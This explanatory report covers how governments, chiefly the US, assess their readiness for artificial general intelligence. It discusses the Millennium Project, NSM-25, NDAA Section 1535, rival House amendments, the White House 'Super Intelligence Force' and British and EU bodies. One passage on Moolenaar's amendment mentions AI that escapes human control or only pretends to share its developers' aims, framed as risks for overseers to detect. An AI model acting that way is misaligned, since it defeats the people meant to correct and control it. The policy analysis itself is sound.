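# Preparing a country for artificial general intelligence: how governments assess their position, their rivals, the bottlenecks and the likely pathways

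## What it means to prepare for AGI before it arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Governments preparing for it assume that it does not exist yet. They try to work out how near it is, who is likely to build it, what holds the builders back, and what the state should do if one of them succeeds. A pre-arrival assessment is a study of these questions made before AGI exists.

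Intelligence agencies have long studied weapons that rivals had not yet tested. AGI is harder to study, partly because experts disagree about what would count as having it, and partly because private companies do most of the building.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general AI

Narrow AI does one job or a few related ones. A chess engine, a tax program and a face-recognition system are all narrow, and each may be far better than any person at its own job but useless for anything else. Developers build a general-purpose model by training one large system on huge quantities of text, code and images. Users can then apply it to many kinds of task, such as translating a contract or repairing a program, without rebuilding it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

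Breadth of this kind falls short of AGI on most accounts. Jerome Glenn placed such systems in a grey area between narrow and general AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper that the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, submitted to the United Nations. One of his examples was DeepMind's Gato, a neural network that could perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato used the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for all of them. Glenn did not count it as AGI, which he thought would have to handle complex new problems that nobody had programmed it for. He also considered "human level" a poor dividing line, since narrow systems had already surpassed people at chess and at predicting how proteins fold.

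The grey area has grown since Glenn wrote. In December 2026 the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best of them succeed half the time on tasks that have checkable answers and take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

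Uneven capabilities make it harder to prepare for AGI. A system may outperform every specialist at one kind of work but do worse than an ordinary employee at another, which makes it unclear whether AGI has arrived, is close, or is a long way off. There may well be no day on which everyone agrees that it is here.

### Three phases of preparation

A government can divide the work into three phases. Before AGI exists, it assesses its position. As systems with general ability emerge, it responds by testing and securing them, consulting allies and carrying out its plans. Once AGI is in ordinary use, it governs the technology through law, inspection and perhaps treaties. The phases overlap because it may be unclear when AGI has arrived, and much of the later work has to begin in the first phase.

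The assessment phase should yield estimates, warning signs and plans, which depend on one another. For example, analysts might judge that a rival is a year behind because it lacks advanced chips. That estimate could go out of date without anyone noticing, so they choose a warning sign in advance, such as a rival model that equals the home country's best using a small fraction of the computing power. A plan then names the official who must act if such a model appears, and the security measures that official may take at the home country's laboratories.

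Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, asked for much the same products in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists and policymakers. He wanted "total situational awareness" for Congress and the executive branch, openness between the frontier laboratories and the government, and classified tests for weaponisation and loss of control. He also wanted early warning of foreign AGI programmes and of destabilising jumps in capability, with response plans ready.

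The usual reason for preparing before AGI is near is that preparation takes time. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says the policy institute's researchers have repeatedly found that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how AI might compress a century of technological change into a decade, adds reasons not to leave every problem to more capable future AI systems: some challenges arise early, some windows of opportunity close early, and first decisions set precedents. Rivals may also find fair terms easier to accept behind a "veil of ignorance", while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

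Beall told policymakers that every month of delay leaves them fewer choices later. He thought they had perhaps 1,000 days, or until late February 2028, counting from the date of his talk. He compared the danger to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he blamed on a failure of imagination rather than a lack of data.

Beall recalled in his talk that many people in the field used to think it dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington at all, because doing so might speed up the risks that worried them. He thought this a mistake, and it did leave legislators ill-informed. But the fear had some basis, because an official who becomes convinced that AGI would be decisive may well conclude that their country should build it first. RAND's researchers look for a partial solution in "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. A study is cheap and a government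 can revise it, so the argument from lead times supports early assessment more strongly than it supports any particular early programme.

### The Millennium Project's early case

Glenn's paper is one of the earlier attempts to raise the transition from narrow to general AI with international institutions. It is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT and a December 2022 meeting. Glenn observed that governments and bodies such as the OECD had by then developed principles for narrow AI but had paid little attention to what should be in place before AGI.

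Glenn's argument depends on a third category, artificial superintelligence, which would set its own goals without human awareness or understanding. If it develops out of AGI, people may not get a later chance to steer it. But they can influence the "initial conditions" of AGI: the values its developers build in, continuous auditing, an off-switch that the system cannot disable, and a log of changes to its network. Someone must then enforce those conditions worldwide, and Glenn thought that a treaty and a governing body might take ten, twenty or more years to establish. Some experts believed that AGI was possible within ten to twenty years, so the work should start at once.

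Counting from 2023, Glenn's schedule yields a working treaty between 2033 and 2043, or later. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* judges it plausible, with substantial uncertainty, that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, so even an immediate start might have been too late. Glenn also used the slowness of treaties to answer the complaint that early rules would stifle research. He replied that no rule could take effect for ten years or more, so early development would go ahead unhindered. This reply creates a problem for his own case, because such a delay also makes the treaty less likely to be in force when it is needed.

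He thought governance would have to keep up with a system that continually rewrites its own code, apply everywhere, and exist before AGI does, and he conceded that this combination looked impossible. A government that accepts the last requirement cannot put off designing governance until the phase when AGI is in use.

Glenn's evidence for an AGI race between states was weaker. He acknowledged that China's 2017 national AI plan does not use the term, but argued that the plan and President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world both referred to AGI, because narrow AI already existed. That does not follow, because a government can want to lead in narrow AI. For its report *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, The Millennium Project later collected the views of 55 AGI leaders on 22 questions, then had 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts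 from 65 countries assess 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance.

### How the idea reached US policy

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap for legislation, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (15 May 2024), includes a short passage on AGI. The senators, who had held nine forums with more than 150 experts in autumn 2023, acknowledged a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI. They also noted that experts did not agree on a definition or on the threshold for declaring it achieved. They therefore encouraged Senate committees to consult experts to define AGI better, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and develop a policy framework from that analysis.

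A pre-arrival assessment lets a government gather facts before it makes policy. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also made two related proposals. It said committees should consider legislation to strengthen intelligence agencies' monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI, and ensure that it continues over the long term. It also said they should develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy treats sensitive nuclear information. The group only encouraged these steps, and on AGI it named no particular committee and set no deadline.

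On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, or NSM-25, as his 2023 executive order on AI required. Biden wrote of "increasingly general-purpose" systems. He acknowledged that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but saw little sign that the forces behind recent progress were weakening: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training data sets.

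Several of Biden's orders were parts of an assessment. He gave the director of the National Economic Council 180 days to coordinate a study of the American private sector's competitive advantage in AI and the risks to it. He suggested that the study cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing resources and the electricity they need, and institutions with enough money and data to develop frontier models. He told the Director of National Intelligence to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt them. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's main contact with developers on model testing, was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and to develop or recommend methods for measuring general-purpose capabilities.

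Together, these orders addressed the country's own position and its bottlenecks rather well. They were weaker on rivals, since the published tasks concerning foreign states dealt mostly with espionage and disruption, and a classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI. None of them set a point at which general-purpose AI would call for a different response. In June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the earlier memorandum was outdated and had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

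Less than a month after Biden issued NSM-25, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, and the first of its ten key ones is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

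The Commission thus began by proposing a programme, whereas the senators had hoped to finish with one. Its recommendation does not estimate how close AGI is or how close China is to achieving it. Its definition of the goal conflates two thresholds. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and says these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first threshold without meeting the second, so Congress could not have told from the text when the project had succeeded.

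*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an early 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, tried to compare the United States and China before proposing a programme. It judged that the United States led in the technical performance of frontier models, that China was better organised to pursue AGI, and that the picture on infrastructure was mixed. It recommended several parallel "moonshots" and a six-month steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940. For current technology, its comparison used measures such as private investment, company formation, patents and publications, which describe a national AI industry but give rather little indication of how far that industry is from AGI.

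The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on the subject that two non-profit groups held at the Capitol in September 2025. Congress then required the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under Section 1535 of its defence policy law for fiscal year 2026.

### The questions an assessment must answer

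A government preparing for AGI must first decide who has the mandate to order the work, who will carry it out, and what information they can obtain. Those doing the work then need a measurable definition of AGI, because without one they cannot tell whether AGI has arrived or is only getting closer. They can then assess where their own country stands, what its rivals can do, and which input (chips, power, data or software) currently limits progress. They must also ask how present systems might become general, since a bottleneck on one technical pathway may hardly matter on another.

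A minister can do little with the findings until someone turns them into forecasts, scenarios and triggers. A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that prompts a government to move from one phase of preparation to the next. Critics will ask whether the assessment is speculation, and the assessors need a way to test whether it is. They also have to tell the people who commissioned the work how much it can establish about a technology that nobody has built yet.

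## Ordering the assessment: laws, bills and the bodies that do the work

A pre-arrival assessment starts when someone with authority tells named officials which questions to answer, by what date and for whom. A good order also gives them staff, money and some way of seeing what the AI companies are doing. Without these, officials can still produce a report, but it will probably repeat what they already knew or could find in public sources.

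The most detailed published order is the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets American defence policy each year. Congress treats it as one of its few essential bills, so members attach measures that might fail alone. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. Many of these provisions aim to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. Section 1535, which became law on 18 December 2025, concerns future AI systems.

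### What Section 1535 requires

Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary chairs it jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. Eleven other officials are members by virtue of their posts: the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer.

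The Steering Committee has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks.
2. Analyse where the technologies that could enable AGI are heading. Congress named frontier models, world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change), agentic algorithms, neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates nerve cells), cognitive science, new chip designs and the infrastructure for using AI at scale.
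3. Assess the possible technological, operational and doctrinal paths of America's adversaries in AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI in the Pentagon's own networks might affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI. It must cover human decision-making, ways for people to override the AI, broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure, and measurable goals.
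6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop options for defending against it.

The Steering Committee must meet at least once every three months. By 31 January 2027 the deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees. The report must be unclassified, and the deputy secretary must make it public, but it may have a classified annex that is not published. The Steering Committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, and Congress did not require it to produce anything in the eleven months after the report.

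This would assess the Pentagon's position more than the country's. The second duty touches on chips and infrastructure, but no duty covers the finances of American AI companies, the national power supply or the security of the laboratories. The studies of technology and of adversaries should yield estimates, and the policy, the strategy and the defensive options are plans. But Congress did not ask for warning signs, so nobody has to name an observation that would show the forecast to be wrong or one that would set a plan in motion.

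The list of members is also narrow. The under secretary for policy has no guaranteed seat, although the first duty is to write a policy. Neither do the commanders who run military operations, although the fourth and fifth duties concern effects on them. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the Pentagon and from "innovation centers", which could include someone from a university or a company. Unless the secretary adds such an outsider, every member works for the Department of Defense. Section 1535 gives the members no power to obtain information from AI developers.

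### How the Senate's version changed

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced the original bill, *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. He proposed calling the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, with the same co-chairs, members, report deadline and end date, but hardly any of the five duties he proposed for it survived unchanged.

Some of the changes improved the assessment. Rounds had asked for the trajectory of adversaries "towards the goal of achieving an artificial general intelligence", which assumes they have that goal. Congress asked instead about their possible trajectories in AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI. Analysts can now answer that a rival is not trying to build AGI, or is putting most of its effort into narrower military uses. Similarly, Rounds wanted an analysis of the current trajectory of technologies that "would support" AGI. The final text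 covers technologies that "could enable" it, and requires the Steering Committee to look at several future periods.

Other changes moved the emphasis from acquiring AGI towards controlling it. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI that considered purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees and partnerships with private companies. Congress dropped the financing ideas and added the policy on evaluation and risk, which now comes first among the duties, and the passages on human override and the quarterly meetings.

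It also dropped Rounds's definition of AGI, so Section 1535 uses the term without defining it, as the legal publication Lawfare noted. When negotiators from the two chambers published their compromise, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition to explain what the new body would study. The Steering Committee will have to choose its own definition, which could take up a good part of its few meetings.

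### Two larger designs from the House

Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on China, proposed a much bigger undertaking in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (25 August 2025). He wanted the secretary of defense to give one office primary responsibility for a ten-year initiative on "advanced artificial intelligence", meaning AGI and other frontier systems.

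Moolenaar's office would start with the developers. Its staff would interview researchers, visit sites and read the companies' safety documents, including their scaling policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. They would work with the director of national intelligence and the secretary of homeland security to judge whether leading American developers could protect their models from China and other well-resourced adversaries. They would also study China's progress under eight headings.

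Several of the ten duties have no real counterpart in Section 1535. The office would assess the danger from AI that escapes human control or acts against its developers' intentions. It would check whether the government could detect early signs of this, such as AI systems that improve themselves or only pretend to share their developers' aims. It would also run wargames and other exercises, write crisis plans, and identify the legal powers, relationships and staff that the Pentagon would lack in a crisis.

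Another duty was to assess a hypothetical secure project, led by the Pentagon, to develop advanced AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme nine months earlier. Moolenaar, more sensibly, wanted the Pentagon to work out the chain of command, the location, the people and resources required, and the geopolitical consequences before anyone decided on such a project.

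*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered on 16 June 2026, includes many of these tasks but organises them differently. It would have amended Section 238 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which governs the Pentagon's work on AI, to require the chief digital and AI officer to also prepare the department for AGI, under the name "AGI Preparedness Initiative". With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports veterans in public office, had already proposed adding AGI threats to the same officer's responsibilities.

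A dedicated cell within the officer's organisation would monitor the progress of China and other adversaries. It would work with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA so that it saw classified reports in time to use them. At least once a year it would produce a classified assessment of adversaries' military AI. It would also judge whether American technology controls were holding them back.

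Harrigan's staffing rules are unusually specific. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI preparedness would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would take placements of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories and companies. Each year the officer would have to tell Congress how many posts existed, how many were filled, how long people stayed and how the pay compared with the private sector. The officer would also have 180 days to propose measurable benchmarks for every duty, and would later have to explain any the office missed.

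The table compares the four texts.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 | Moolenaar's amendment | Harrigan's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | December 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Leadership | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Same | One office, which the secretary of defense would choose | Chief digital and AI officer |
| Contact with AI developers | No provision | No provision | Document reviews, interviews, site visits | Document reviews, staff placements |
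| Staffing rules | None | None | First report must set out staffing needs | Minimum qualifications, special hiring authority, annual staffing report |
| Reports to Congress | One, by 31 January 2027 | Same | Within 90 days, then every 180 days | Within 180 days, again within 180 days, then every year |
| Duty to publish | Yes, the unclassified part | Same | None | None |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | Same | Ten years after enactment | None |

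If Congress had enacted Moolenaar's amendment with the rest of the act on 18 December 2025, the Pentagon's first report, on organisation and staffing, would have been due by 18 March 2026. A report with findings would have been due by mid-September, four and a half months before the Steering Committee's only report, and another by mid-March 2027. Over ten years Congress would have received about twenty reports. Analysts who misjudged a rival's position would have had an occasion to correct the error within six months, whereas the Steering Committee would have to arrange any such review itself.

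Frequent reports leave staff less time to find things out. Neither House member required publication, so outside researchers would have had little chance to check the forecasts. That would have been a serious loss on a subject where experts disagree so much, and Section 1535 is better designed on this point.

Under Harrigan's arrangement, the chief digital and AI officer would assess adversaries' AI, run a research programme on countermeasures, educate senior officers about the threat and continue to lead the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. An office with all these jobs benefits if the threat looks large. Harrigan gave Congress benchmarks for measuring the officer's performance, but no independent body would review the office's estimates of adversaries' AI.

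### What became of the amendments

Moolenaar and Harrigan submitted their texts to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may debate on the floor. For the 2026 act, the committee's *House Report 119-255* recommended a structured rule, under which only selected amendments go forward. The committee proposed the same procedure for the 2027 bill, and its list of amendments is numbered past 1,300. A submission is therefore little more than a sign of one member's interest.

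Moolenaar's design did not shape the body that Congress created in December 2025. Section 1535 does not provide for a lead office, reports every six months or a ten-year term. Basumallik and colleagues also do not list his initiative among the act's notable AI provisions.

The 2027 act was still unfinished in December 2026. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page compromise on 8 December. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961. The Senate wanted to combine this one with many other bills, including one to keep the government funded, and the two chambers had not yet agreed on how to pass it.

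Harrigan had wanted his text in the part of the act on research programmes. No section heading in that part of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), mentions AGI, but headings are a poor guide. Section 1535's heading does not mention AGI either, and Congress placed that section in a different part of the fiscal year 2026 act, Title XV, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes as covering cyberspace.

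Most of the AI measures in the earlier drafts concerned systems that the Pentagon already uses or could soon buy. A House Armed Services subcommittee text had sections on reporting AI incidents and on deploying models quickly. By July 2026 the House and Senate drafts also covered autonomous weapons, AI agents, competition between suppliers and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Steering Committee does not need a new mandate from the final act to finish its report, because Section 1535 stays in force until the end of 2027 unless Congress repeals it.

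### Time, staff and attention

The Steering Committee's thirteen members are senior enough to settle arguments that their subordinates cannot. They control budgets, and the services are more likely to carry out a plan that their own deputy heads helped to write. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to get action on software modernisation and autonomous systems. They think the Steering Committee could force the department to do planning it might otherwise neglect.

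They also think it could easily become a box-checking exercise. Depending on when the secretary set it up and how quickly it first met, it might hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. If each lasted two hours, the members would spend six to eight hours together on six duties, only one of which is forecasting AGI technologies. Congress gave them no dedicated staff and no budget. The members may well delegate the work to people with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies the law's requirements and leave the harder disagreements for later.

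The department may not have many people to spare. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported unfilled posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office. A new committee that must borrow its staff competes with existing offices for the same few specialists. Harrigan's annual count of filled posts would at least have shown Congress how serious the shortage was.

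As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the secretary had set up the Steering Committee by the April deadline, or that it had met. Both may have happened anyway, since Section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce either. This is a weakness in the design, because if nothing had happened, Congress might not find out until 31 January 2027 unless a member asked sooner, as Senator Jim Banks did in March 2026 when he requested a staff briefing on the department's plans.

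Congress set a better reporting rule elsewhere in the same act. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching its main milestones, beginning with its own creation. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the Steering Committee would have benefited from a similar rule.

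The two bodies' schedules are also badly matched. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish its framework, four months after the Steering Committee's report is due. It has until 1 January 2028, the day after the Steering Committee ceases to exist, to complete its assessments of the department's major AI systems. The officials who forecast AGI may therefore have to work without the department's own systematic tests of current AI.

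Even those tests need only cover systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and they exclude systems that it uses solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Forecasters would also learn the most about what is coming from these systems.

The department's leaders have already taken a position on one of the questions the Steering Committee must study. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers intend. He may be right, but the Steering Committee is supposed to develop a "risk-informed" strategy, and its members work for him. They would have to contradict him to conclude that the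 Pentagon should wait before adopting some advanced system.

A stronger design would probably combine parts of the four texts. It would keep Section 1535's public report and senior co-chairs, and give the co-chairs a small permanent staff with the qualifications Harrigan wanted. The visits to developers and six-monthly reports that Moolenaar proposed would help the staff keep up with the technology. A few outside reviewers with security clearances would also help, though none of the texts requires them.

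### The White House's own arrangements

The executive branch can act without waiting for Congress. Basumallik and colleagues describe two tasks that President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth. He had 120 days to work with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence agencies to revise procurement so that the government could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which he must then review every year as AI's capabilities change.

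Those deadlines fell on 3 October and 3 September 2026, long before any deadline for the Steering Committee or the assessment team to deliver its work. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate the procurement review with the team's guidelines for buying models. Both tasks concern the use of AI that exists or will soon be on sale. They matter to a pre-arrival assessment mainly because a department with access to the newest models from several companies can test the models' abilities directly instead of relying on what the companies report.

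In the autumn the White House created a body with a broader purpose. The administration announced an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force is meant to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

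*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Trump chose Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to head the Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) listed four leaders: Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, a post that carries a seat on the Steering Committee, so he is an obvious person to link the two bodies.

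The Force held its first meeting on 15 October, eleven days after Trump's announcement, and formally adopted a charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Clayton said the members used the meeting to set up protocols, committees and a study of risks, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026). The Force also told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days run from the first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Steering Committee's report is due.

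Because the director of national intelligence leads it, the Force should have better access to secret information about rivals than a committee confined to the Pentagon. Its connection with the six developers may also give it a view of their work that Section 1535 does not provide. But Stan noted that the Force has no statutory authority. Its instruction to the companies to report incidents therefore depends on their willingness to comply, or on powers that its members hold in their regular jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to file reports about their business.

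The president can redirect or abolish a body that exists only at the president's wish. Congress can question the body, but no law requires it to finish its risk study or publish the result. The Steering Committee is slower and has fewer contacts outside the Pentagon, but the law requires the deputy secretary to publish its findings.

Daws also reported that Clayton might let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards. This could bring in technical knowledge that the government lacks. It would also give the companies influence over how the government measures their systems, and they have a commercial interest in the results. An assessment that depends on such standards needs some tests that the companies did not design.

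### Arrangements outside the United States

Britain assigns testing and foresight to separate bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, some of them before release, and publishes some of its findings. Developers give it access by agreement, since no British law requires them to. The Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, looks further ahead, and in 2023 it published a set of scenarios for frontier AI in 2030.

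Either half of the British arrangement would supply something Section 1535 lacks. A committee with its own testers could check a forecast against the newest models, and a foresight office has people whose regular job is to think about uncertain futures. The risk is that the testers and the foresight office stop working together. Test results go out of date within months, so scenarios from 2023 are useful in 2026 only if somebody has checked them against later test results.

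The European Union relies on legal powers under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk across the Union. This gives the Commission stronger access than the Pentagon's Steering Committee or Britain's institute has. However, its task is to enforce rules on models that companies already provide. It would need a separate instruction to forecast when AGI might arrive or recommend what Europe should do about it.

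Governments can also share some of the work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which is public, brings together research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries supports the experts who write it. The writers use published evidence and do not recommend policies, so the report does not cover what a rival is hiding or how a government should respond.

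The international report is therefore a sensible starting point for a country with no frontier developers and a small civil service. Officials there can take the general science from the report and spend their own time on matters nobody else will study for them, such as the country's power supply, its access to foreign chips and models, and the ministries that would have to act first.

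## Choosing a definition that can be measured

Section 1535 doesn't define AGI, so the Steering Committee's findings will depend a good deal on the definition its members choose. If AGI means outperforming experts at a few dangerous skills, they may have to report that it already exists and that securing it is urgent. If it means matching an educated adult in every kind of mental work, today's models probably fall short, and the report would be a forecast of future systems.

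A definition is measurable if two competent teams testing the same model separately would reach the same conclusion. Few official definitions come close to meeting this standard.

### The wordings in American law and bills

Senator Rounds defined AGI in S. 2604, the U.S. Senate bill that preceded Section 1535, as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". He contrasted them with narrow systems designed for specific tasks. That contrast excludes a chess engine but no current frontier model, so only the quoted words can determine which frontier models count as AGI. Two teams applying those words would soon disagree. They would need a list of cognitive tasks to decide what counts as "most", and Rounds did not supply one. They would also have to decide whether "human intelligence" means an average adult's or a specialist's, and whether "potential"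 includes a model that has not matched people yet but could do so with better tools.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the final text of the law, which mentions AGI in four of the Steering Committee's six duties but does not define it. The text defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", the second of which matters only for choosing members. It also leaves "advanced" undefined, although the first duty concerns AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. A model that surpasses all others during development becomes an existing system once it is finished, and on a literal reading the policy would then no longer cover it.

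Moolenaar largely avoided the problem in his U.S. House amendment. He defined "advanced artificial intelligence" as AGI and other systems at the frontier of performance, including those that match or exceed experts in key skills or areas of knowledge. His examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, self-improvement, and military strategy. His office could start work on a model with one of these skills without deciding whether the model was AGI.

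Harrigan's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives uses nearly the same list, without military strategy, but sets a higher bar. AGI must match or exceed expert performance "across a wide variety of domains", though Harrigan did not specify how many. A tester can compare a model with professional hackers, but other domains on the list, such as "model autonomy" and an AI system's self-improvement, have no obvious human experts.

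He also told the Pentagon to develop its own definitions of "tiers" of AGI, which officials would use to direct intelligence collection, procurement and national strategy. This is probably the most useful sentence on definitions in any of the bills, because it links the definitions to decisions.

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina took a different approach in a June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House. It defines an AI system as "advanced" if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it, or if it reaches thresholds that the secretary of defense sets on tests of reasoning, coding, planning and other abilities. Two teams with the training records would nearly always agree on whether a system meets the first criterion. But OpenAI used about three times that much computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the criterion would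 cover many models that nobody now considers advanced.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

President Trump complicated the vocabulary on 29 September 2026 with an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" (The White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

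Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social media account, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

The order defines super intelligence using the existing definition of AI in title 15 of the United States Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so the order's term includes even spam filters.

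Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name was already in use. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people, a later and more dangerous stage than AGI. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as "one type of AI". In the order's vocabulary, their proposal would sound like a ban on all AI. Agencies adopted the new name quickly. By 30 September 2026, the standards agency NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017).

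The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit a proposed legal definition. He was also to advise whether Congress should change existing references to AI in statute. No draft had become public by early December, though he may have submitted one privately, since the order did not require him to publish it.

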